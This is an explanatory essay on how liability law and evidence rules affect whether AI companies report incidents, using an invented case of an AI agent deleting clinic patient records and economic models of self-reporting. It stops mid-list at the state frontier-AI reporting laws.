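# AI incident reporting and liability law: getting firms to disclose failures

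## How an incident report can be used against the firm that files it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have. Incident reporting means telling a government agency, other companies with similar systems, or the public about such events. Aviation has relied on it for decades, and health care, environmental law, the car industry and cybersecurity have their own versions. AI companies are newer to it. The EU's AI Act and a California law now require some of them to report the most serious events, but for most failures the company decides whether to record them and whom to tell.

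Liability law makes a company pay for harm it has caused. An honest incident report can help engineers elsewhere avoid the same mistake, but lawyers for the injured can also use it to win a case against the company, and a regulator can use it to justify a fine.

### An invented incident

Suppose a software company sells a chain of medical clinics an AI agent, a program that carries out office tasks without step-by-step instructions. A clerk asks the agent to clear duplicate entries out of the patient database. It deletes 40,000 records, most of which are not duplicates, and the newest backup is three weeks old. Two days later, an engineer at the software company writes a memo to colleagues explaining that the agent had permission to delete in bulk and treated any record with a missing field as a duplicate. The engineer adds that testers saw the same behaviour in March and that the team put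 off a fix to keep the release date, and recommends that a human confirm every future bulk deletion.

Any company building a similar agent would want to read this memo, and so would the clinics' lawyers, who may get it even if the company never chooses to share it. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand the other's documents, a request for everything about the deletion would cover the memo. To refuse, the company would need a privilege, which lets a party withhold a document or communication, or the related protection for material prepared for litigation. Neither ordinarily covers a note from one engineer to others. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Subsequent Remedial Measures Rule*, a guide to how evidence law treats changes made after accidents, describes accident investigation reports as open to discovery in some states unless such a protection applies. Even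 if the memo were inadmissible, meaning that no one could use it as evidence before the jury, it could still lead the clinics' lawyers to the testers who saw the fault in March.

The legal risk therefore begins when the firm writes the memo, and McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, gives this risk as a reason companies avoid making such records. Filing the memo with an agency or publishing it adds another risk, because people can learn from it that they have a claim. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, observed in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) that people harmed by an AI system often lack proof of it or never learn that an AI system was involved. Disclosure helps them connect the injury to its cause. That is its purpose for a patient whose record vanished, but it can also bring the company another lawsuit.

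### What the memo proves

Most US claims for accidental harm fall under tort law, which is largely state law that judges have built up case by case. The most common claim is negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty, usually of reasonable care, and breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them was direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have anticipated that sort of harm.

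The engineer's report contains much of the evidence the plaintiff needs. The sentence about bulk permissions shows how the agent caused the loss. The sentence about March is evidence of breach, since a jury may well think a careful company would have delayed the release. It also shows that the company could foresee what happened.

Injury is harder to establish. Courts have been reluctant to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses such as lost revenue, so the clinics may have to rely on their contract to recover the cost of cancelled appointments. A patient can establish injury more easily. If the deleted record noted a penicillin allergy and a doctor then prescribed penicillin, the patient has a physical injury, which negligence claims ordinarily cover.

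Courts may become less reluctant to hold developers liable for economic harm. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that they should let people recover for such harm from a negligent developer when its model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. One precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that fraud was a special risk. If judges apply that reasoning to AI agents, a record of how a model behaved in testing becomes more valuable to plaintiffs.

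Under strict product liability, the plaintiff need not show that anyone was careless, only that a commercial seller sold a product in a defective condition and that the defect caused an injury. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours this approach for AI because it focuses on defects in the product rather than the developer's often opaque practices, and so encourages safer design from the start. Whether an AI agent counts as a "product" is still disputed, but courts have let juries hear claims about software-driven systems on this theory. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an opinion holding that a reasonable jury could find a defect in the design of Tesla's driver-assistance system. The memo would help a plaintiff here too, because its account of how the agent confuses incomplete records with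 duplicates is close to a definition of the defect.

### The second accident

If the plaintiff wins, the court awards compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiff's losses and can include money for pain and suffering. In exceptional cases it adds punitive damages to punish and deter especially blameworthy conduct. Reckless indifference to the rights of others can qualify, and one modern formulation asks whether the defendant consciously disregarded a known and substantial risk. The total award can therefore depend more on what the company knew, and when, than on how the accident happened.

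Now suppose that six months pass, the confirmation step has reached only some customers, and the agent wipes a dental practice's records. The dentist's lawyer can use the memo about the clinics as proof of notice, meaning that the company knew of the danger beforehand. Notice is also easier to establish than the defect itself. Earlier accidents normally have to be substantially similar to the one at trial, but courts in the cases in Midpage's online case summary *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* apply a looser standard when the plaintiff offers earlier accidents to show notice.

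*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) arose from an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot bent down to look for a dropped phone, ran through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, and hit a parked car and the two people standing beside it. The plaintiffs wanted the jury to hear about earlier Autopilot crashes. In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida admitted three of those crashes on the questions of design and notice and excluded the rest, according to Midpage's summary of the order. Tesla objected that the drivers and circumstances differed, but for the three crashes the judge left those differences for the jury to weigh.

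The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to the estate of the woman who died and $23.1 million to the survivor, plus $200 million in punitive damages, more than four times the compensation. Jurors do not itemise their reasons, so nobody can say how much of the $200 million was due to the earlier crashes. The punitive award may also be overturned. In July 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, asked the appeals court to reverse it, arguing in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury had blamed the driver most and that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible. Even so, a company lawyer deciding today whether engineers should write frank memos will have the size of the award in mind.

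Internal documents were also prominent in a recent California trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google liable for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used their apps compulsively since childhood. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that jurors saw Meta's memos, including one showing that 11-year-olds, who were below the minimum age, were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. That sum is trivial for either company, but about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. The memos were not incident reports, which would have been more direct evidence.

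### Regulators and customers

A regulatory penalty is a fine or other sanction for breaking a rule, and it does not depend on a victim's claim. The memo matters here if it contradicts something the company has said publicly. Suppose the company advertised the agent as safe for medical records when it already had the March test results. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, has acted against companies over their claims about algorithms, as NTIA notes. States can do the same under their own laws. The day before the California verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. If the software company files its memo with the agency that enforces such rules, the agency gets the evidence without requesting it.

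Other clinics may also read about the deletion and cancel their contracts, which no rule of evidence can prevent. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the reputational harm of litigation deterred companies more than the money they lost in court. A reporting law that dealt only with lawsuits would not reduce the fear of losing customers.

### Why the repair has more protection than the explanation

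US evidence law already has a rule for a problem of this kind. After the deletion, the company adds its confirmation step. The injured patient's lawyer would like to tell the jury that the company could have done so earlier and was therefore at fault. Under *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs trials in federal courts, the lawyer may not. When someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the measure is inadmissible to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. (The words about products date from 1997; before then the courts disagreed.)

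The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. The first was that a repair is not really an admission of fault, since a blameless company might make one too. The committee quoted an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that because the world "gets wiser as it gets older", it must have been foolish before. The second reason, which the committee found more persuasive, was that the law should not discourage people from making things safer.

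Some lawyers doubt that the rule does much to encourage repairs. *Rationale*, a section of a treatise on evidence, gives the example of owners of a dangerous place who ask an attorney what to do after an accident. The attorney would surely tell them to make the repair, because the accident has put them on notice and a second one would be far worse for them. On this view, fear of another lawsuit is enough to prompt the repair even without the rule. But that fear gives a firm a reason only to fix the agent, not to write down why it needed fixing.

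Several limits on Rule 407 matter for the memo:

- The plaintiff may use the repair for other purposes. If the company's witness testifies that a confirmation step was not feasible, the patient's lawyer can show that the company added one the following week. The company can close that door by conceding the point.
- Only measures that follow the injury in question count. The confirmation step came after the clinics' loss but before the dentist's, so at the dentist's trial Rule 407 gives it no cover.
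- The measure has to be the defendant's own. If the patient sues only the clinics, the rule does not keep out the software company's fix.
- Courts disagree about motive. McQuillan (2023), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, contrasts a case about hernia mesh, in which the judge required a causal link between the accident and the later change, with one about a cooling device, in which the appeals court called the maker's reasons irrelevant. A company that updates its agent every few weeks may struggle to show which update answered which accident.

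The rule's most important limit is that it covers corrective measures but generally not investigations. In *Ponds et al v. Force Corporation*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana considered a document much like the engineer's memo. Two days after a railcar accident, the injured man's employer had written a "Root Cause Investigation Report" that summarised the event, stated its cause and listed seven corrective actions, including retraining staff to face the direction of travel. Everyone agreed that the report itself was admissible. The judge excluded the list of corrective actions, relying on an appeals court's reasoning that only the changes that follow an investigation, and not the investigation itself, can make an accident less likely. Two years later, in *Rigsbee v. City County of Honolulu* (2019), a U.S. District Court treated a report on a death in the line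 of duty the same way, admitting the factual background and analysis and excluding the four pages of recommendations.

If that is applied to the memo, the jury doesn't see the advice about human confirmation, but it does see the cause of the deletion and the sentence about March. A company is therefore safer in court if it repairs its agent without explaining why.

State courts have their own versions of the rule. The Massachusetts Guide to Evidence's *Section 407. Subsequent remedial measures* (2026) records that judges there have extended the exclusion to the results of a defendant's own investigation. That would help the engineer a good deal, although plaintiffs can still use later repairs to show what a defendant knew. The Texas Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect*, by contrast, makes a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about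 a defect admissible to prove the defect. If the software company counts as a manufacturer, an email telling its other customers to switch off bulk deletion could be used as evidence against it.

### Reporting, sharing and near misses

The risk a company takes by disclosing a failure depends on whom it tells. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing, which people often confuse. Its paper *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes incident reporting as formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria. The information flows one way, usually because a law requires it. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments about weaknesses and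 threats, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It runs in several directions and lasts only while the participants trust one another.

A company's decision to report also depends on whether the law requires the report or the company would be going to a regulator voluntarily. If the report is mandatory, failing to report is itself a breach, so the company weighs the risk of reporting against the penalty for being caught. If it is voluntary, there is no such penalty, so the company needs to expect that reporting will bring some advantage or at least do it little harm.

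Suppose the clinics' backup had been ten minutes old, so that staff restored the records over lunch and no patient was harmed. This would be a near miss, an incident that could have caused harm but did not. Other companies could learn the same lesson from it, and the patients would have nothing to sue over. The memo could still hurt the company, because if the dental practice later loses its records, the memo can help show that the company already knew of the risk. Mandatory reporting rules also tend not to cover near misses. The Forum thinks voluntary channels suit them better, and warns that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report. Its members have an interest in that conclusion because they would bear the burden of any wider duty, but the prediction that companies would share less is plausible.

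### The design problem

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but also a reason to avoid discovering or recording it. According to Ramakrishnan, a developer that studies its system's risks can cite that work as evidence of reasonable care. OpenAI cited its safety testing this way in response to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. But a plaintiff may be able to use the same files to prove causation and to show that the developer knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Liability can also affect engineering decisions. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it may have logs of who used it for a cyberattack. If it instead releases the model for anyone to download, which is riskier, victims will often be unable to show which model the attacker used, so causation is harder to prove.

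Replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve this problem. A plaintiff would no longer need to prove carelessness, but proof of it would still raise the damages. Evidence that the product causes harm would become more dangerous for a firm to hold, since it alone might decide the case. Legislatures could reduce the problem by abolishing punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Ramakrishnan thinks they should not, because compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care, and concludes that some regulation before harm occurs is necessary, in the form of a legal duty to investigate, with independent parties able to check.

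The argument that liability discourages firms from recording problems is based on incentives and on experience with toxic substances and other dangerous products, not on measurements of how often AI developers have avoided writing something down. Lawsuits also uncover information, because plaintiffs who must prove negligence have to look for evidence. Research that Ramakrishnan cites on car recalls found that private litigants' investigations helped to start some recalls. Nobody has worked out which effect is larger for AI. Missing records are a greater worry for AI than for most products because so much of the expertise needed to understand the risks is inside the companies.

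Lawmakers who want more reports can protect either the report or the firm that files it. Making the engineer's memo privileged or inadmissible protects the report, but the patient can still sue and prove the same facts from the agent's logs, the database and the testers' evidence. Federal law gives this kind of protection to accident reports by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. Midpage cites an appeals court for the rule that these reports cannot be used in a civil suit at all. Tesla lost its case even though the judge excluded the board's own reports. The plaintiffs could still use the factual reports by the board's investigators. A safe harbor protects the firm by removing a stated penalty or liability if the firm meets stated conditions, such as reporting within a deadline. A patient whose claim falls within the safe harbor gets less, or nothing, however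 good the evidence.

If the logs have expired and the testers have left, the memo may be the only remaining evidence of what happened in March. A rule that keeps it from the patient then protects the company nearly as much as a safe harbor would.

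## When a firm gains by reporting

The software company has its engineer's memo and must decide whether to send it to a regulator. Economists treat a choice like this as a comparison of expected costs, meaning each possible loss multiplied by the chance that it happens. A one-in-five chance of losing $10m, for example, has an expected cost of $2m. A company that cares only about money will report an incident if

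*(chance of a claim after a report × damages) + regulatory penalty + cost of preparing the report*

comes to less than

*chance of discovery × (damages + extra sanction for concealment)*.

The extra sanction is what a company pays for not reporting, on top of what it owes for the harm. It might be a larger fine or punitive damages. Drivers face a similar sanction. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) point out in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that hit-and-run laws generally make failing to report an accident a crime in itself.

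### A worked example

Suppose the deletion did $10m of harm and any claimant would recover all of it. If the company stays silent, it has a 20% chance of being found out, in which case it pays the $10m plus $30m for hiding the incident. If it reports, it has a 90% chance of facing a claim, and it also pays a $3m penalty and spends $500,000 on staff and lawyers' time to prepare the report. These figures are invented to show how the parts of the formula interact.

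| Rules | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 × $10m + $3m + $0.5m = $12.5m | 0.2 × ($10m + $30m) = $8m | Stays silent |
| Penalty waived | 0.9 × $10m + $0.5m = $9.5m | $8m | Stays silent |
| Penalty waived, and privilege cuts the chance of a claim to 50% | 0.5 × $10m + $0.5m = $5.5m | $8m | Reports |
| Penalty waived, no privilege, concealment sanction raised to $50m | $9.5m | 0.2 × ($10m + $50m) = $12m | Reports |

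Waiving the penalty, the obvious concession for a regulator, does not by itself make reporting cheaper than silence here, because most of the cost of reporting comes from the patients' claims, which the regulator cannot waive. The waiver still matters because neither of the other measures works without it. Privilege alone would cut the cost of reporting to $8.5m, still $500,000 more than the cost of silence. The higher sanction alone would raise the cost of silence to $12m, still $500,000 less than the $12.5m cost of reporting.

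The table leaves out the cost of losing customers. If the company would lose $4m in cancelled contracts whenever a failure became public, it would again stay silent under either of the last two sets of rules, because reporting makes that loss certain and silence carries only a one-in-five chance of it. A regulator that can keep the company's name confidential can therefore offer protection from this loss that a court does not. A near miss has led to no damages yet, so reporting one costs little unless it raises the risk of punitive damages after a later accident.

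### What each route does to the firm's care

Privilege and a higher sanction both lead the company to report, but they change what an incident costs it, and so what it will spend to avoid one. With neither in place, the company stays silent and each incident costs it $8m on average. That cost falls to $5.5m with privilege and rises to $9.5m with the higher sanction, which is close to the $10m of harm.

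Now suppose the confirmation step slows every customer down and costs the company $7m in lost business for each mass deletion it prevents. The step is still worth adding, since each deletion does $10m of harm. A company facing a cost of $8m or $9.5m per incident will add it. Under privilege, the company faces only $5.5m, so it will report the incident but won't add the step.

Under the starting rules, patients recover $2m on average, because four times out of five nobody finds out about the incident. They recover $5m with privilege and $9m with the higher sanction. So a privilege that makes it harder to sue can still leave victims better off if the firm would otherwise have said nothing, but it leaves them worse off if the incident was going to come out anyway. A single rule for all incidents will help some victims and hurt others.

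Other companies can also use a firm's reports to prevent their own accidents. If one report on bulk deletions led five competitors to add a confirmation step, the public might gain even though the reporting firm had become a little less careful. The firm leaves this gain out of its calculation because it receives none of it, and its competitors may prefer to wait for others to report.

### Setting the price of a report

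A government that knew all the figures in the table could avoid most of this trade-off. Kaplow and Shavell proved a version of this. In their simplest model, people choose whether to do something harmful, and each person gains a different amount from doing it. An authority examines people with probability *p*, at some cost per examination, and anyone it catches pays a sanction *s*. Someone who owns up beforehand pays a smaller sanction *r* and is not examined. Owning up is worthwhile if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*.

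If the authority sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*, the harmful act costs an offender the same, on average, as it did when nobody could report, so the same people commit it. But the authority saves money because it no longer has to investigate those who have confessed. People who dislike risk also gain, because they face a certain payment instead of a gamble. The result also holds when the harm depends partly on luck and people report the harm rather than the act, as when a company takes precautions and reports when they fail.

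In the worked example *p* is 0.2 and *s* is $40m, so a report should cost the company $8m, a discount of 80%. With the penalty waived, a rule that cut the chance of a claim to 75% would bring the cost of reporting to exactly $8m. The company would report, and its reason to take care would be as strong as before. Kaplow and Shavell assume that people who are indifferent tell the truth; a cautious regulator would set the cost slightly below $8m. Cutting the chance of a claim to 50% would reduce the company's cost by $2.5m more than is needed to get it to report.

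Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts for owning up were usually too small, since they were often modest even when the chance of punishment was well below 100 percent. They also argued that the discount should shrink as the authorities learn more. A suspect who confesses just after a crime, when the police have little evidence, should get a much larger reduction than one who confesses when the case is nearly complete. By the same logic, the software company should get a much smaller reduction if it files its report after a journalist has called.

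One difficulty in applying the model to AI incidents is that it assumes a single authority sets both sanctions. In practice, nobody sets the total a firm pays when it reports an incident. An agency can control its own penalty, but damages depend on juries and on how many victims sue. At the starting point, expected claims are $9m, already more than the $8m at which the firm would be willing to report. An agency with no power over evidence or concealment sanctions therefore cannot get the firm to report, however much it reduces its own penalty.

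The saving may also be smaller. In the model the authority doesn't investigate those who confess, but a regulator that receives a report about an AI agent will often want to investigate to learn what went wrong. Processing reports costs money too. Kaplow and Shavell calculated that if collecting each payment has a fixed cost, self-reporting saves money only when that cost is low enough relative to the cost of an examination. With a 20% chance of examination, it must be less than a quarter of the cost of an examination. They inferred that minor violations may not be worth reporting. But their calculation counts only savings in enforcement. They mention in a footnote that an early report of a toxic spill may help to limit the damage, and an early report about a faulty agent could similarly limit the harm to everyone still using it.

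### Nobody knows the chance of discovery

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority chooses *p*, the chance of discovery, by deciding how many people to examine. For most AI incidents, no agency examines companies at a known rate. Discovery depends on whether a patient notices a missing record, whether the clinic connects it with the agent, and whether an employee talks. Estimating the chance of discovery would require knowing how many incidents companies have kept quiet about.

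A small difference in the estimated chance of discovery can change whether the firm reports. With the original concealment sanction and no concessions, the firm reports only if it thinks that chance is above 31%. Waiving the penalty lowers the threshold to about 24%, and adding privilege lowers it to about 14%. If the regulator believed the chance was 25% and the firm believed it was 20%, the regulator would expect the waiver to be enough, but the firm would stay silent, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

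Investigators can also discover the harm but fail to trace it to its cause, an error that Kaplow and Shavell include in their model. If investigators who look into the deletion trace it to the agent only half the time, the company's expected cost of staying silent falls from $8m to $4m, and the cost of reporting has to fall correspondingly. In the model, such errors increase the advantage of self-reporting, because the authority has to carry out more investigations and each report spares it one.

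An authority can also make the opposite mistake and blame a firm that did nothing wrong. If the reporting discount works perfectly, everyone who caused harm has already confessed, so the only people left to punish for staying silent are innocent, as Kaplow and Shavell note. Real regimes never work that well, but this is a reason for caution about very large concealment sanctions where it is hard to establish whether an AI system caused the harm.

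Companies also differ in how easily others can discover their failures. According to Kaplow and Shavell, one reason some people do not report themselves in practice is that they know their own circumstances make them unlikely to be caught. A discount set for the average firm will therefore draw reports mainly from firms whose incidents had a fair chance of coming out anyway. The best-hidden incidents, which may be the ones other companies would learn most from, will go unreported.

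### Harms larger than the firm can pay

A concealment sanction works only if the company has the money to pay it. Kaplow and Shavell assume that the largest possible sanction, which might be everything the offender owns, is at least as large as the harm. Many AI start-ups would not own enough to cover the harm from a serious accident.

Suppose the software company has assets of $15m. If it stays silent and someone finds out, it loses all $15m, even if it legally owes more. Silence therefore costs it $3m on average, even if the concealment sanction rises from $30m to $50m or $500m. A report costs $5.5m, even with the penalty waived and privilege in place. To get this company to report, the rules would have to cut the chance of a claim below 25%, and a company paying that little per incident has very little reason to prevent one.

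Large developers can have the same problem if the harm is large enough. Suppose a developer worth $1bn has a model that contributes to $5bn of damage. If it reports, a 90% chance of a claim gives it an expected loss of $900m. If it stays silent, a 20% chance of discovery gives it an expected loss of $200m. The developer prefers silence, and no concealment sanction can change that, because the damages alone would take everything it has. Although a disaster on that scale would be hard to hide, the developer might be able to hide its model's part in it.

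In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) argues that liability alone leads companies to take too little care when victims might not sue or when the company could not pay in full. Regulators, however, don't know enough about the risks, and in the model it is generally best to use both liability and regulation. That conclusion applies fairly well to reporting, because a regulator can require or inspect logs before an accident, while the company still has something to lose.

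Prison is another possible penalty, since it does not depend on a company's assets. Kaplow and Shavell show that threatening prison for failure to report makes a reporting scheme cheaper to run, and if the threat leads everyone to report, the state never has to carry it out. This holds only if the authority makes no mistakes about who caused the harm.

Insurance would help victims collect, but it weakens the firm's incentive to prevent harm unless the premium reflects the risk, which at present it often does not. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits inside existing cyber and liability policies that do not mention AI, so insurers are covering the risk without charging for it. Some have begun to exclude it. For the largest harms, the report suggests government backstops and special arrangements such as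 a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers. Several of its contributors work in insurance and would benefit from a larger market, but the observation about premiums does not depend on their forecasts. A company whose insurer pays the claim and never adjusts the premium has little financial reason to hide the incident or to prevent the next one.

### The incentive not to look

The formula applies only to incidents the company knows about. Suppose instead that nobody at the company reviews the agent's logs, and the clinics' staff blame a faulty disk. The company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and a court would struggle to call its silence concealment. If the chance of discovery is still 20%, the incident costs the company $2m on average, because it may owe damages but would face no extra sanction.

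Once an engineer notices, the expected cost jumps to $8m under the starting rules, $5.5m with the waiver and privilege, and $9.5m with the waiver and the higher sanction. The higher sanction did best on care, but it does worst here because it gives the company the strongest reason not to look.

A company that looks for faults can also benefit by repairing the ones it finds. In the example, each future deletion that a repair prevents saves the company $2m, the cost of an incident it doesn't notice. With the higher sanction, noticing an incident costs an extra $7.5m, so the repair would have to prevent four more to cover that cost. With privilege, the extra cost is $3.5m, and preventing two would be enough. This is the best argument for privilege in the example, though it concerns getting firms to look for failures rather than to report those they have already found.

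Firms that face liability can still have good reason to learn about risks. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) found that under strict liability, and without insurance, firms acquire as much information about risk as is best for society. This is because a firm that pays for all the harm it causes gains as much as society does from learning how to avoid it. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that would do $10m of harm and takes $1m to fix. The test and possible repair cost $300,000 on average, compared with $1m in expected harm without the test, so a firm that always pays for the harm will run the test.

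If victims can trace the harm to the firm only one time in five, skipping the test costs the firm $200,000 in expected damages. Running it still costs $300,000, so the firm doesn't test. A court could restore the incentive to test by multiplying damages by five in the cases where victims do trace the harm. This is the standard economic remedy for harm that often goes undetected, and it works as long as testing doesn't make detection more likely.

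Reporting a failure often increases what a firm can expect to pay, and higher damages can then discourage reporting. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) studied companies that are liable for their employees' wrongdoing. Monitoring employees lowers such a company's expected liability by discouraging some wrongdoing, but raises it by producing evidence of the wrongdoing that still occurs. They call the increase the "liability enhancement effect".

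In one example, a company can either monitor its staff or not. Without monitoring, five employees break the rules and the government catches one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the rules but the government catches half, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring, and it will choose not to monitor. If the fine is $10m, monitoring adds $5m to the company's expected fines. If lawmakers double the fine to put more pressure on the company, monitoring adds $10m.

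This matters even if the government is not certain to get the evidence. Arlen and Kraakman mention the securities firm Princeton Newport. Its own trading records led investigators to suspect an employee, and its taped phone calls later supplied evidence against the firm. An AI company's logs could also provide leads and evidence, and they hold far more information than a few phone tapes.

In other cases monitoring prevents enough wrongdoing to pay for itself, but the company still does too little of it. Suppose monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from five to two and raises the chance of detecting each one from one in five to one in three. The company's expected payment then falls from one fine to two-thirds of a fine. If each fine equals the harm from one wrong divided by the one-in-three chance of detection, the company saves an amount equal to the harm from one wrong. It would therefore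 spend no more than that on monitoring, even though monitoring spares society the harm from three.

### Making ignorance expensive

Arlen and Kraakman proposed making monitoring a legal duty. In the pure form of the rule, a company that monitors properly is not liable for its employees' wrongs, so the evidence it gathers cannot hurt it. A duty also helps a company keep its word. A company may promise its staff that it will report every violation and then, when one occurs, decide that it is better off staying silent. Employees who foresee this will not take the promise seriously. They have more reason to believe it if breaking it is also illegal.

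But a company that can escape all liability by monitoring no longer pays for the harm it causes, so it will sell too much of a dangerous product and neglect precautions that the duty doesn't cover. Arlen and Kraakman therefore preferred a mixed system in which all firms would face high penalties. Firms that monitored, investigated and reported would get a reduction but still pay an amount equal to the harm divided by its chance of detection. If good monitoring detects half of all incidents, the reduced penalty is twice the harm. They judged that neither the federal sentencing guidelines for companies nor the privileges many US states had created for environmental audits got these incentives right.

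The weak point is that courts have to tell good monitoring from bad. *Organizational Misconduct* criticises liability rules based on compliance programmes. It argues that courts and agencies know too little about whether such programmes work, so companies adopt largely cosmetic ones that reduce their legal liability without reducing misconduct. An AI company could likewise log everything its agents do without anyone reading the logs. Arlen and Kraakman accept that uncertain standards cause trouble, but say that even a badly specified duty will produce some monitoring, whereas ordinary strict liability may produce none.

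Their analysis needs some adjustment for AI. It mainly covers deliberate wrongdoing, which monitoring deters because employees fear getting caught. That fear doesn't stop an office agent from deleting records by mistake, so monitoring prevents such accidents only if engineers act on what they find. If they repair the fault quickly, monitoring could prevent more harm than it does with employees, since one update can correct every copy of the agent at once. If the company postpones the repair, as it did in March, monitoring still produces the evidence but prevents almost no harm.

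AI companies also have more chances to look for problems, or to avoid looking, than the usual theory of product liability allows for. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) sets out an idealised model in which the firm receives no private information between the sale and the accident. That suits a bottle of cola, but a company that runs an agent on its own servers can learn something new about it every day, so it has to keep choosing not to know.

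All of these models treat the company as a single calculating decision-maker. *Battle for our Souls* (Arlen and Kornhauser, 2022) draws on psychological evidence that people also care about others, make most decisions intuitively and respond to the law's condemnation as well as its penalties. The engineer who wrote the memo may have done so simply because patients could get hurt. The models probably describe the company's lawyers better than its engineers, so they may predict decisions about filing reports better than decisions about investigating faults.

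### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed that legally requiring companies to disclose everything they know about failures can leave the public with less information, because companies will find out less.

In the model, each firm sells a different product and does not know how dangerous that product is. It can pay to test the product, at a cost that varies from firm to firm, but customers cannot see whether it has done so. If disclosure is voluntary, firms announce good results and withhold bad ones. Customers grow suspicious of a silent firm, but only up to a point, since it may not have tested at all.

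Some invented figures show how disclosure rules affect testing. Suppose an AI tool earns $9m if customers know it is safe, $1m if they know it is dangerous and $4m if nobody knows, and that it is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns $5m on average, $1m more than one that does not. Under voluntary disclosure, customers are a little suspicious of silence, so a silent firm earns $3m. A firm that tests earns $9m if the tool is safe and $3m if it is dangerous, because it can stay silent and customers cannot tell it from firms that never tested. That averages $6m, $3m more than it would earn without testing. A firm whose test costs $2m will therefore run it only if the law lets it keep the result to itself.

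Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall, because firms share more of what they know with customers under a mandatory rule but learn more under a voluntary one. Polinsky and Shavell reach essentially the same conclusion when firms are liable for negligence. Under strict liability the choice makes no difference, because customers who always receive full compensation have no reason to care how risky the product is.

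These results apply less directly to incident reports than they may seem to. In the model, the public gains from voluntary disclosure because it hears more good news about safe products. An incident report is bad news almost by definition, so a voluntary scheme cannot count on that gain. Under negligence, every firm in the model also takes proper care, so no court ever finds one liable. No memo could then prove carelessness, and the legal danger of writing one is absent by assumption. The result for strict liability fails if the firm goes bankrupt, and it is of little help to a patient who never chose the agent.

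Polinsky and Shavell gave each firm a different product so that one firm's disclosures would not affect another's. But that effect is the main purpose of incident reporting. It may be unusually strong in AI because, according to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. A fault that one customer finds may be present in thousands of other products. The case for mandatory disclosure is therefore stronger than in the original model, although a firm that expects to have to disclose faults still has less reason to look for them.

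In principle, the solution is to regulate how much firms investigate as well as what they disclose. Polinsky and Shavell say that if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should require them to disclose whatever they find. Regulators already do a little of this. US rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test against a flame for 30 minutes but not to check whether the smoke is toxic. Such a rule would be harder to write for an AI agent that can attempt almost any office task and changes every few weeks. A duty to keep logs and review a sample of them would be easier to specify, and an inspector could at least check whether anyone had read them.

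## Deciding which AI events must be reported

In the United States, no law clearly requires the software company to report the deletion of the clinics' records. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no broad US rule makes AI developers disclose dangerous behaviour before it has caused concrete harm. Older, general laws cover some AI incidents. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice of breaches that expose certain personal information, but the agent deleted the records without exposing them. In the EU the loss of personal data also counts as a breach, so clinics there would normally have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours.

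The laws written specifically for AI apply to few companies and, in the United States, to very few events.

### The rules in December 2026

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording on incidents. Each applies to frontier developers, companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and requires them to report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

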